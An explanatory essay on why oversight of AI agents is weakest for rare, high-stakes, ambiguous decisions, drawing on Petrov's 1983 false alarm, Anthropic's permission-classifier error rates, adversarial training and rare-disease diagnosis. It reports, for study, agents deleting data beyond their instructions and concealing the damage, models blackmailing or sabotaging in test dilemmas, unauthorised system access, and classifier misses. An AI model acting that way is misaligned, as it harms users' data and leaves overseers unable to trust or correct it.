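# Why AI oversight is weakest for rare, high-stakes, ambiguous decisions

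## What are rare, high-stakes, ambiguous decisions, and why does oversight need feedback?

An AI agent is an AI system that can act by using tools to run code, edit files, send messages and call other programs. People oversee agents by training them, testing them, and watching and reviewing what they do. All of this depends on eventually finding out which of an agent's decisions were right. For most decisions that is easy enough, because the code runs or it fails. But some decisions are rare, can do lasting damage and are hard to judge even afterwards. For these, people may learn the right answer too late, or in too few cases to conclude much. This problem is older than AI, and a well-known example comes from the Cold War.

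### A missile warning in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on an interview with him, the system gave the alert its "highest" reliability rating.

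According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Petrov had about ten minutes to judge whether the warning was real. His briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, so it seemed odd for one to begin with five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, but it could detect only missiles that had already risen above the horizon. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

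Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, disputes the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that nobody would have launched anything based on that information. He said the alert went up the chain of command automatically, and a launch would have required several further steps and direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov had to decide without knowing how much depended on his decision.

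Petrov faced a rare decision. False alarms were fairly common, but alerts for five missiles at the top reliability rating were not, and no real attack had ever occurred. The recorded base rate of real attacks (the share of all cases in which one occurred) was zero, so Petrov had never seen what a true alert looked like on his screens.

It was also high-stakes, because a single decision could do harm that no later correction would undo. As he told the BBC, "nobody would be able to correct my mistake". Whether harm is irreversible doesn't depend on its size. A large data loss is expensive but reversible if the company can restore the data from a backup, while even a small password leak is irreversible because whoever has read the password can't be made to forget it.

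And it was ambiguous: the evidence supported more than one answer. Petrov later put the odds at 50-50.

Petrov was lucky, though, to get quick and indisputable feedback on his decision. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds, and programmers rewrote the software to filter out such signals. The next year, according to a technical analysis on armscontrol.ru, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated a satellite in a different orbit to backing up the others. But the outcome showed much less about Petrov's own judgement. If the odds really were even, an officer tossing a coin would have been just as likely to be right, and nobody could test Petrov on nine more alerts like it.

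### What oversight does with a verdict

Broadly, oversight is all the training, testing, monitoring and review people use to find and correct an AI system's mistakes. Many authors define it more narrowly. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and stepping in, typically while it runs, to reduce risk. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control, which prevents failures before or during operation. They argue that oversight depends above all on the ability to detect failures, and that oversight after the fact also requires the ability to reverse them or at least repair the damage. For example, a bank that discovers a fraudulent payment in time can take the money back.

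To detect a failure, someone has to judge the decision. Feedback is a judgment of a past decision that people can use to train or assess whoever made it, and the ground truth is the correct answer they score the decision against. Human experts need feedback too. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn its regularities.

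In training, developers adjust a model towards decisions that people, or another model standing in for them, have marked as better. Without such marks, they have nothing to adjust it towards. Some of these marks come from everyday use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the approvals and corrections users give an agent can be used for further training. In testing, people compare an agent's decisions with answers they already have. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might produce, so testing before release always misses some failures that later appear in use.

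Live review also needs feedback, even though the reviewer judges an action before it has had any outcome. The reviewer has to have learned what a bad action looks like, and whoever relies on the reviewer needs to know how many bad actions the reviewer misses.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how quickly verdicts run short. Its "auto mode" uses a permission classifier, an automated check that allows or blocks an agent's action before it runs. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026, this check now replaces the usual requests for a user's permission by default on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two error rates for it:

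- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector or reviewer flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions from sessions of Anthropic's own employees, it was 0.4%.
- The miss rate is the share of real events that a detector or reviewer fails to flag. On real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it was 17%.

The second figure, a 17% miss rate, comes from 52 cases, of which about nine were misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. Each case required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice, record and label it, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

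Anthropic also tuned the classifier's first stage and compared alternative designs on those same 52 cases. This was reasonable with so few cases, but a system's score on cases used to design it is weaker evidence of how it will do on new ones. Using verdicts to design an oversight system therefore makes them less useful for testing it, so a team with only 52 has to choose how to use them.

Setting limits in advance needs less feedback than other kinds of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, describes it as one of four forms of oversight work, along with planning jointly with the agent, monitoring the agent in real time and reviewing the result. A limit such as "never delete anything in the production database" works from the first day, without any record of past decisions. But somebody must be able to write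 the limit down beforehand, and a ban broad enough to stop every dangerous deletion will also stop many useful ones.

### Ten verdicts a year

A hypothetical company's coding agents carry out one million actions a year. Nearly all are routine, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. Twenty, a base rate of one in 50,000, are irreversible deletions made after an engineer asked an agent to get rid of something without making clear how much. In half of these cases, someone later establishes whether the engineer wanted that deletion, which gives the company 10 usable verdicts a year. In the other half, nobody finds out, perhaps because nobody misses the data or because the engineer can't remember what the request was meant to cover.

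The numbers are made up, but such deletions do happen. In one incident Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists a worse case from July 2025, in which a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

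Agents don't reliably report such mistakes themselves, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 reports of agents damaging or exposing files, 39% of them involving deletion. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a rough comparison for the figure of 20 in a million. Researchers had the company's model Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents of many different customers, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible, or roughly 8,000 in a million. That category is much wider than the invented company's 20 deletions, which destroy something in response to an unclear request, because it also includes actions like sending an email to a customer. The deletions would be one in 400 of the irreversible actions. A real company might have more or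 fewer of them, and would probably struggle to count them, because spotting an unclear request takes judgement.

Companies could also pool their cases, and public catalogues already collect some incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, though some are researchers' demonstrations that harmed nobody. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) counts 199 incidents, 67 of them involving coding agents. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. But a catalogue of failures leaves out the cases where an agent got the same sort of decision right, so companies can't use it to calculate an error rate.

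### Three separate effects

Rare decisions produce few verdicts. Suppose the company's agents get 1% of their decisions wrong, whatever the kind. They would make about 10,000 errors a year across a million actions, which is plenty for training and testing. But with only 20 unclear deletions a year, they would get one wrong every five years on average. Since only half of those deletions ever get a clear verdict, the company would expect to identify one such error per decade.

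People normally improve a system by letting it try, watching it fail and correcting it, but a company can't do that with deletions that might wipe out its customers' data. High stakes also raise the reliability that people need to see. An error rate of one in a hundred is a nuisance for edits but may be intolerable for ruinous deletions, and showing that a failure is very rare takes more evidence than showing that it is fairly rare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human checkpoints to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing them as agents demonstrate reliability. That rule is sensible, but an agent with ten verdicts a year will take a very long time to demonstrate reliability. Caution also removes some of the evidence, because a reviewer who blocks a suspicious deletion prevents anyone from seeing whether it would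 have done harm.

Ambiguity makes each verdict less trustworthy. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that ran DROP TABLE, a command that deletes a whole database table, on production systems. This looked alarming, but on review both deletions turned out to be authorised and harmless, because the developer had created the tables shortly before as scratch space. The same command on another table could have been a disaster, so a reviewer has to know what the developer wanted, which the command alone does not show. Anthropic had the same problem with its classifier. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words amounted to consent.

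Asking the user afterwards helps, but the answer may depend on how things turned out, so some of the company's ten verdicts may be wrong. If two are wrong, an agent that decided all ten cases correctly would score eight out of ten, and training on those verdicts would push it towards the wrong answer in those two cases.

It is useful to keep the effects apart because they call for different remedies. Reliable backups would make the deletions recoverable. The company would still have only ten verdicts a year, but it could learn from its errors without permanently losing data. Requiring engineers to name exactly what they want deleted would settle more of the cases but would not change the stakes. Sharing records with 99 similar companies would raise the total to 1,000 verdicts a year, but half of all cases would still be unresolved, and the same doubts would remain about the other half.

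### A claim that could be false

The claim that oversight is weakest for rare, high-stakes, ambiguous decisions means that, for the same effort, people will find and correct a smaller share of an agent's mistakes on them than on common, low-stakes, clear ones, and will be less sure how large that share is. The claim would be false if agents applied what they learn from ordinary work so well that they made mistakes no more often on the rare cases, and if people could verify this. It would also be false if another source of verdicts on whether decisions were right made up for the missing verdicts.

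Language models are trained on accounts of far more rare cases than any engineer or duty officer will ever meet, so the company's agents have more to go on than its ten verdicts. People can also simulate rare cases. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions and on 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, each with a known correct answer.

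## Can an AI agent be trained for decisions it almost never meets?

Developers train an AI system largely by correcting decisions it has already made. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a condition under which this method can work even for unfamiliar decisions. That condition also helps explain why the method breaks down when a single mistake is final.

### Mistakes that people can afford

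Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. He doesn't expect the real world to be like this, but the assumption lets him set aside catastrophes and work separately on finding a good training objective.

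When the stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee difficult decisions. The system may handle a new kind of decision badly at first, but people then judge those decisions and retrain the system on them, which makes the errors less common. Because each error does little harm, the total harm done while the system adjusts is also small.

Christiano also states this as a formula. Suppose a system makes T decisions, no single decision can lose more than ρ, and k decisions go by before training catches up with the latest data. The aim is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within roughly ρ × k × √T. Because of the square root, the average loss per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. For example, if a system makes a million decisions with a lag of 100, and no decision can lose more than a dollar, its total loss would stay within $100,000, or ten cents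 per decision, leaving out constant factors. After 100 million decisions, the average would be at most one cent. Mathematicians have proved bounds like this for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect something similar for them.

Suppose one of those million decisions could destroy data worth $10 million. The same formula then allows a loss of a trillion dollars, which is too high a limit to be useful.

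Suppose an agent deletes the wrong database. Someone notices a few days later and marks the deletion as a mistake, and the developers retrain the agent, which now handles similar requests better. Every step of this routine worked as intended, but the data is still gone. Retraining more often wouldn't have helped, because even an immediate correction would come after the deletion. The company also gets little benefit from the lesson, because the agent might not see another request like this one for months, whereas a lesson about everyday editing may be useful within the hour.

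### One critical decision in 50,000

Random sampling finds few examples of rare decisions. If 20 in a million actions are unclear deletions, a developer at the hypothetical company who labels 50,000 randomly chosen actions would find one on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. Only half of these deletions ever get a clear verdict, so the chance of finding no usable example is 61%. At a minute per action, the labelling would take more than 800 hours.

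The developer could search the logs for deletion commands instead of sampling at random. That would save most of the 800 hours, but a year's logs would still yield only ten verdicts.

The company could also weight the rare cases more heavily or repeat them in the training data. If it counted each of its ten verdicts a thousand times, they would make up about 1% of the training signal instead of 0.001%. A model that got all ten wrong would then score noticeably worse, so training would push it to get them right. But the training data would still contain only ten distinct deletions, and the model might learn accidental features of them, such as the name of a particular table. Any mistaken verdict would also be counted a thousand times.

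Synthetic cases can add the missing variety. A developer, or more likely a language model, can write thousands of unclear requests with different databases, users and wording. Whoever writes a case can also decide what the fictional engineer wanted, so every case comes with a verdict. But these verdicts are only as good as the writer's idea of how engineers behave. Real engineers may be unclear in ways the writer never imagined, or may not have had anything definite in mind. Developers also can't learn from invented cases how often real ones occur.

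### Hunting for failures

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that a model handles badly and then train the model on them. In a Redwood Research project, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make a model extremely reliable this way (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*).

They used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model continued short excerpts from fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that injured a character. The failure they wanted to eliminate was an injury that the classifier let through. After training a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets, they attacked it in three rounds:

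- Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples designed to slip past the classifier.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased such examples, which produced another 12,514.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples. The classifier became harder to attack. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final version. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes.

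Adversarial training made failures harder to find, but it did not make them measurably rarer on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 snippets without selecting for injuries, and 2,447 of them contained one. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these.

A very strict threshold accounted for much of both classifiers' low miss rate. They blocked any snippet they rated as having more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, so they rejected around a quarter of all harmless snippets. This hardly mattered for stories, because the language model could write another sentence. But a coding agent usually can't replace a blocked deletion with a different one that does the job equally well.

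The team later said that its first public account of the project had been too positive. Using the rewriting tool, one member took only about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being an injury. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make it more likely to flag those attacks but no better at spotting injuries elsewhere. Still, the team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because the models were small and it had retrained only once while collecting examples with its best tool. Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline, so the classifier had never trained on anything like the exploding eyes.

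Today's models are far larger, so those particular failures are weak evidence about them. A more lasting limitation is that the method needs someone who can recognise a failure. The team chose injuries partly because non-experts can spot them easily, and assumed that people could reliably detect a catastrophe during training. Injuries were also about 1,200 times as common in the unselected snippets as unclear deletions are among the company's actions. Adversarial training can produce many examples of rare cases, but to label an unclear deletion, the labeller would still have to know what the engineer wanted.

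### Whether good behaviour carries over

Nobody can write every rare case in advance, so preparing a model for them depends largely on whether it applies what it has learned to situations unlike its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time.

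The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it faced similar dilemmas and declined to misbehave, but this reduced its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts by giving the model additional instructions, which they removed before training. The most effective instructions were to acknowledge its uncertainty openly and to leave the final decision to humans when it disagreed with a rule. Training on the resulting transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. The model declined to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its reasons more often in the second.

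The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. With 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations, the misbehaviour rate fell to about 1%, a result that had taken about 85 million tokens of lookalike dilemmas. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the lookalikes did not reduce misbehaviour on audits the researchers had kept separate.

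If developers train an agent on thousands of the company's synthetic deletions and then test it on more of the same kind, it may do very well while remaining unreliable on real requests. The test would then no longer reveal the problem. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar case at Anthropic, which trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas until its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

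How a model applies a lesson to new situations also depends on what it learned earlier. In experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Developers who check only the final stage of training could therefore miss part of why a model acts as it does in a new situation.

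By the end of the year, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, was describing the broader picture as mixed at best. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who measured improvements on particular tests, while Lindsey was commenting on alignment training in general. Real incidents are consistent with Lindsey's assessment. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

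These experiments also differ from the company's deletions in the information available. A model in the blackmail scenario has all the information it needs to decide against blackmail, while an agent facing an unclear deletion may have excellent values and still lack the information to tell which files the engineer meant. The habit of stopping to ask when an instruction is unclear and the action is irreversible might carry over, and an agent could practise it on thousands of ordinary requests.

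### The counter-evidence from rare diseases

Medicine provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can handle cases they have rarely encountered. Many diseases are so rare that a doctor may never see a patient with one, but language models have been trained on information about them from textbooks, case reports and genetic databases.

In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) tested two models on 90 patients from a network that takes on some of the hardest cases to diagnose. All 90 had eventually received a diagnosis, typically more than seven years after their first symptoms. Each model listed possible diseases based on a written clinical summary, and doctors scored the lists without knowing which model had produced them. Lists from OpenAI's GPT-4o included the exact final diagnosis for 12 patients (13.3%),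 while clinical review by the network's own doctors had reached it for 5.6%. Lists from the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, included it for 10%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the doctors.

The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they got credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere on their lists, while the doctors' figure counts diagnoses they had made. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger. The study is good evidence that AI systems can solve some rare problems, though not that they do so reliably, since GPT-4o's lists left out the exact diagnosis for 78 of the 90 patients.

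Some newer systems look up similar cases instead of relying only on what they absorbed in training. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) describes one, Deep-DxSearch, and attributes its large gains on rare diseases to searching past patients' cases with confirmed diagnoses. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on example diagnoses often made models worse on unfamiliar groups of patients, apparently because they had memorised links between specific diseases and symptoms. A company with ten verdicts a year could also search its past cases, but it would have very few.

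Medical researchers can also get feedback on a system by checking its reasons, without waiting for the patient's outcome or knowing the correct diagnosis. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that ten rare-disease specialists reviewed 180 cases handled by DeepRare, a system that ranks possible diagnoses from among 3,134 diseases. They gave the references it cited an average accuracy score of 95.4%. That score doesn't show whether the diagnoses were correct, because a system can cite sound literature in support of the wrong disease.

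All this probably depends quite a lot on written records with known answers. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies covering 4,762 cases, found a high risk of bias in most of the studies, mainly because the cases already had a known diagnosis. Researchers need a known diagnosis to score an answer, so the tests leave out patients whose illness nobody ever identified, and those may well be the hardest cases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used unpublished records from 158 hospital admissions, which makes it less likely that a model has already read about the patients but still leaves out the undiagnosed ones.

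Part of the diagnostic work is also done before a written summary exists. Someone has examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which findings were worth recording. Real diagnosis often starts with an ambiguous complaint and proceeds through repeated questions and tests, as Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DxDirector*. They built a system to direct that whole process, with doctors doing only the clinical work it can't do itself, and evaluated it on cases that included rare diseases. If systems like this work well on new patients, the objection about written summaries will be much weaker.

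The medical studies weaken the argument from rarity much more than the arguments from high stakes and ambiguity. A patient's disease leaves traces that another test may detect, and thousands of earlier patients have had something similar. But when an engineer tells one of the company's agents to "get rid of the old data", the engineer may be the only one who knows what that meant, and the agent can't find out by reading more about databases. A list of possible diagnoses is also only a suggestion, and a doctor can order another test before treating anyone.

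### Learning by asking

An agent that doesn't know what an engineer wants can ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out mathematically how much asking can help an agent when some mistakes are irreparable.

In each round of their model, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for the round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in it, given that none has happened already. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of surviving all the rounds, so small risks matter. An agent that survives each round with probability 0.999 has an excellent average payoff but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

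The agent never observes these payoffs, just as people in real life see whether a disaster happened but rarely learn how likely it was. Its only feedback is the mentor's answers. The agent has two goals. Over a long run, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe should come arbitrarily close to the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help should fall towards zero.

The agent can learn from past answers only if situations are related to one another. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in a similar one adds only a small risk, and that the risk is smaller the more alike the two situations are. They call this local generalisation.

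Their first result is negative, even with this assumption. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a slight risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in any other. The agent can't ask about every section, so it has to guess in most of them.

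Suppose there are a million rounds and 30,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 29,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half the rounds that fall in them, or roughly 480,000 times. The risk of catastrophe from each wrong guess is at most one in 60,000 and averages one in 120,000. With that many wrong guesses, the agent has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 100% for the mentor.

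The positive result also requires that the mentor's policy (a rule for which action to take in each situation) belong to a known family of policies that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is final. The family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how hard it is to learn. If situations arrive with enough randomness, a finite VC dimension, which is a less demanding condition, is enough. The 30,000 sections violate this requirement because the mentor's answers can still form any pattern as the number of sections grows.

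When the condition holds, the agent can keep a set of candidate policies, ask the mentor in a small random share of rounds, and give less weight to policies that disagree with the answers. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. The random questions keep mistakes few, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each one can be. Together they allow both the extra risk of catastrophe and how often the agent asks to approach zero.

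*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to environments where an action can permanently change which situations come next. In its example problem, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which until it is too late. Some earlier guarantees avoided this difficulty by judging an agent only in the situations it reached, so an agent in Hell would count as successful because every action there is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average shortfall in reward and how often it asks for help both approach zero, so it can learn to be useful as well as safe.

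However, an agent can take a very long time to become self-sufficient. The guarantees depend on how many numbers are needed to describe a situation so that similar situations end up close together. Ignoring constant factors, Plaut and colleagues' 2025 bound for avoiding catastrophe lets the agent ask for help in about 3% of a million rounds if one number is enough. If ten are needed, the agent can ask in 53% of rounds, and halving that percentage would take about four million times as many rounds. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might ask much less often, but ten numbers is very few for describing a company's databases and what its engineers want done with them.

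Similarity is especially hard to judge when decisions are ambiguous. The agent needs to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, even if it has no full theory of which situations are alike. The commands to delete a scratch table and a customer table can be almost identical, and so can the engineers' requests. An agent that compares only the wording will treat deleting the customer table as familiar and go ahead. To ask for help at the right moment, it has to recognise that the difference between the tables matters, which is much of what it was supposed to learn from the mentor.

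### Who the mentor would be

Both guarantees are relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues accept that mentors may be imperfect but argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better not to build the application.

"Almost always" becomes a harder standard to meet as decisions accumulate. Suppose a mentor faces 20 unclear deletions a year, handles each one safely 99% of the time, and every failure is irreparable. The mentor has an 82% chance of avoiding catastrophe over one year, but only a 13% chance over ten. An agent that matches the mentor perfectly will do no better. For a 99% chance over ten years, the mentor could fail only about once in 20,000 such decisions. Whether human reviewers are anywhere near that reliable is an empirical question.

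For many unclear deletions, though, the right mentor is easy to find, because the engineer who made the request usually knows what it was meant to cover. Asking before the deletion also produces a verdict that the company might never get later. An engineer who isn't sure can tell the agent to leave the data alone, which is safe even if it turns out to have been unnecessary. If the agent asked before every irreversible action, it wouldn't have to recognise which requests are unclear. At the rate Anthropic measured across its customers, it would ask about 8,000 questions a year, or 22 a day.

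Human help is less reliable for rare diseases. The network's doctors had reached the right diagnosis through clinical review for only about one in 18 of the patients in Shyr and colleagues' study, so an AI system that could not diagnose one of those cases would often have been referring it to people who could not diagnose it either. Doctors can order more tests before choosing a treatment, but Petrov had about ten minutes, and waiting would not have been safe if the missiles had been real. Nobody at headquarters had ever seen a real attack on those screens either.

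## How much testing would show that a rare failure is rare enough?

Suppose the hypothetical company will let its agents handle unclear deletions alone once it has good evidence that they get fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. It starts recording their decisions and so far has found no errors. A short statistical calculation called the rule of three shows how many decisions without an error it needs.

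### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an agent gets any one of these deletions wrong. The chance of getting one right is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting n right in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided the cases are independent of one another. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. So the company can look for the value of p at which a run of n clean decisions would happen only 5% of the time:

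(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. That leaves np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 1 in 20.

To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 clean decisions. At 20 decisions a year, that takes 150 years, or 300 if it can count only the half that get a clear verdict. After the first year, with ten clean verdicts, the exact formula still gives a bound of 26% on the failure rate. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 4,700 decisions.

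These waits are long because an agent that gets one in 1,000 decisions wrong would make only one mistake every 50 years at this pace. To rule out that failure rate, people would have to watch for about three times as long. For a 99% chance of ten safe years, a mentor would need a standard of one failure in 20,000, which would take 3,000 years to demonstrate.

### When the count starts again

The formula assumes that all 3,000 decisions test the same system. If the company replaces the model behind its agents, later decisions test a different system, which may have flaws the old one lacked, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. A company that changes models every three months would see about five unclear deletions per model and learn the right answer for two or three of them.

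Developers know something about a new model before it makes its first decision. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, argues that nobody would build a driverless car without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much a clean record adds to the confidence people already had. The message still defends the simple calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even when nothing changes is certainly too optimistic.

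For example, suppose developers have good reason to think there is a 90% chance that a new model gets only one in 10,000 deletions wrong, and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it get one in 20 wrong. After 60 clean verdicts, the chance that it has the flaw falls to about 0.5%. Collecting 60 verdicts would take six years instead of 300. But the result depends heavily on the developers' starting beliefs, and 60 verdicts do almost nothing to confirm the figure of one in 10,000.

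Test results can mislead when the cases differ, even if the model never changes. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 clean deletions involved scratch tables and only 100 involved customer tables. The bound of one in 1,000 then applies to that mixture. For customer tables alone, the company has 100 clean decisions and a bound of about 3%. The discussion under *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the example of a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and may be useless in cold rain.

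Developers could also run an agent through 3,000 generated deletions in an afternoon. If none failed, they could put an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the agent's failure rate, but only for deletions like the generated ones.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago, when they wanted the software that keeps an aircraft in the air to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method available to them could avoid such impractical amounts of testing.

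They also considered a popular way to avoid this much testing, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer compares their answers. If two versions each failed in one hour out of 10,000, and did so independently, they would fail together in one hour out of 100 million. But programmers may all make mistakes on the same difficult case. Showing that the versions fail independently would require measuring how often they fail together, which takes as much testing as before.

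Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by a different argument. They showed that if people start with no strong beliefs about a program and it runs for some period without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without a failure. If the company's agents handled 200 unclear deletions correctly over ten years, the company could be fairly hopeful about the next few but should expect roughly a 50% chance of at least one mistake in the next 200.

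Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level about 64 million miles would be enough. At 50% confidence, the company would need about 700 clean deletions, which would take 35 years.

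A record with no deaths only shows that the death rate is below a certain level. To estimate a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind, including RAND's, relied on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are very few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, because that comes from the same formula as the rule of three.

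### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi fleet in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock called for. But their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, regardless of fault. The company says it has not yet driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

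Waymo's other figures still allow a rough estimate. It reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58, so at most three were fatal, leaving aside any for which Waymo hasn't obtained the police report. The 95% upper bound would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of the three were fatal, and about 2.9 if all were.

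Even in the best case, then, the cars would not have driven quite far enough to show that their death rate is below the national average for human drivers. That average is a crude comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures are for city streets. However, the reduction in serious injuries is far too large to be luck, and common crashes take far fewer miles to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found, over only about 50 million miles, 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

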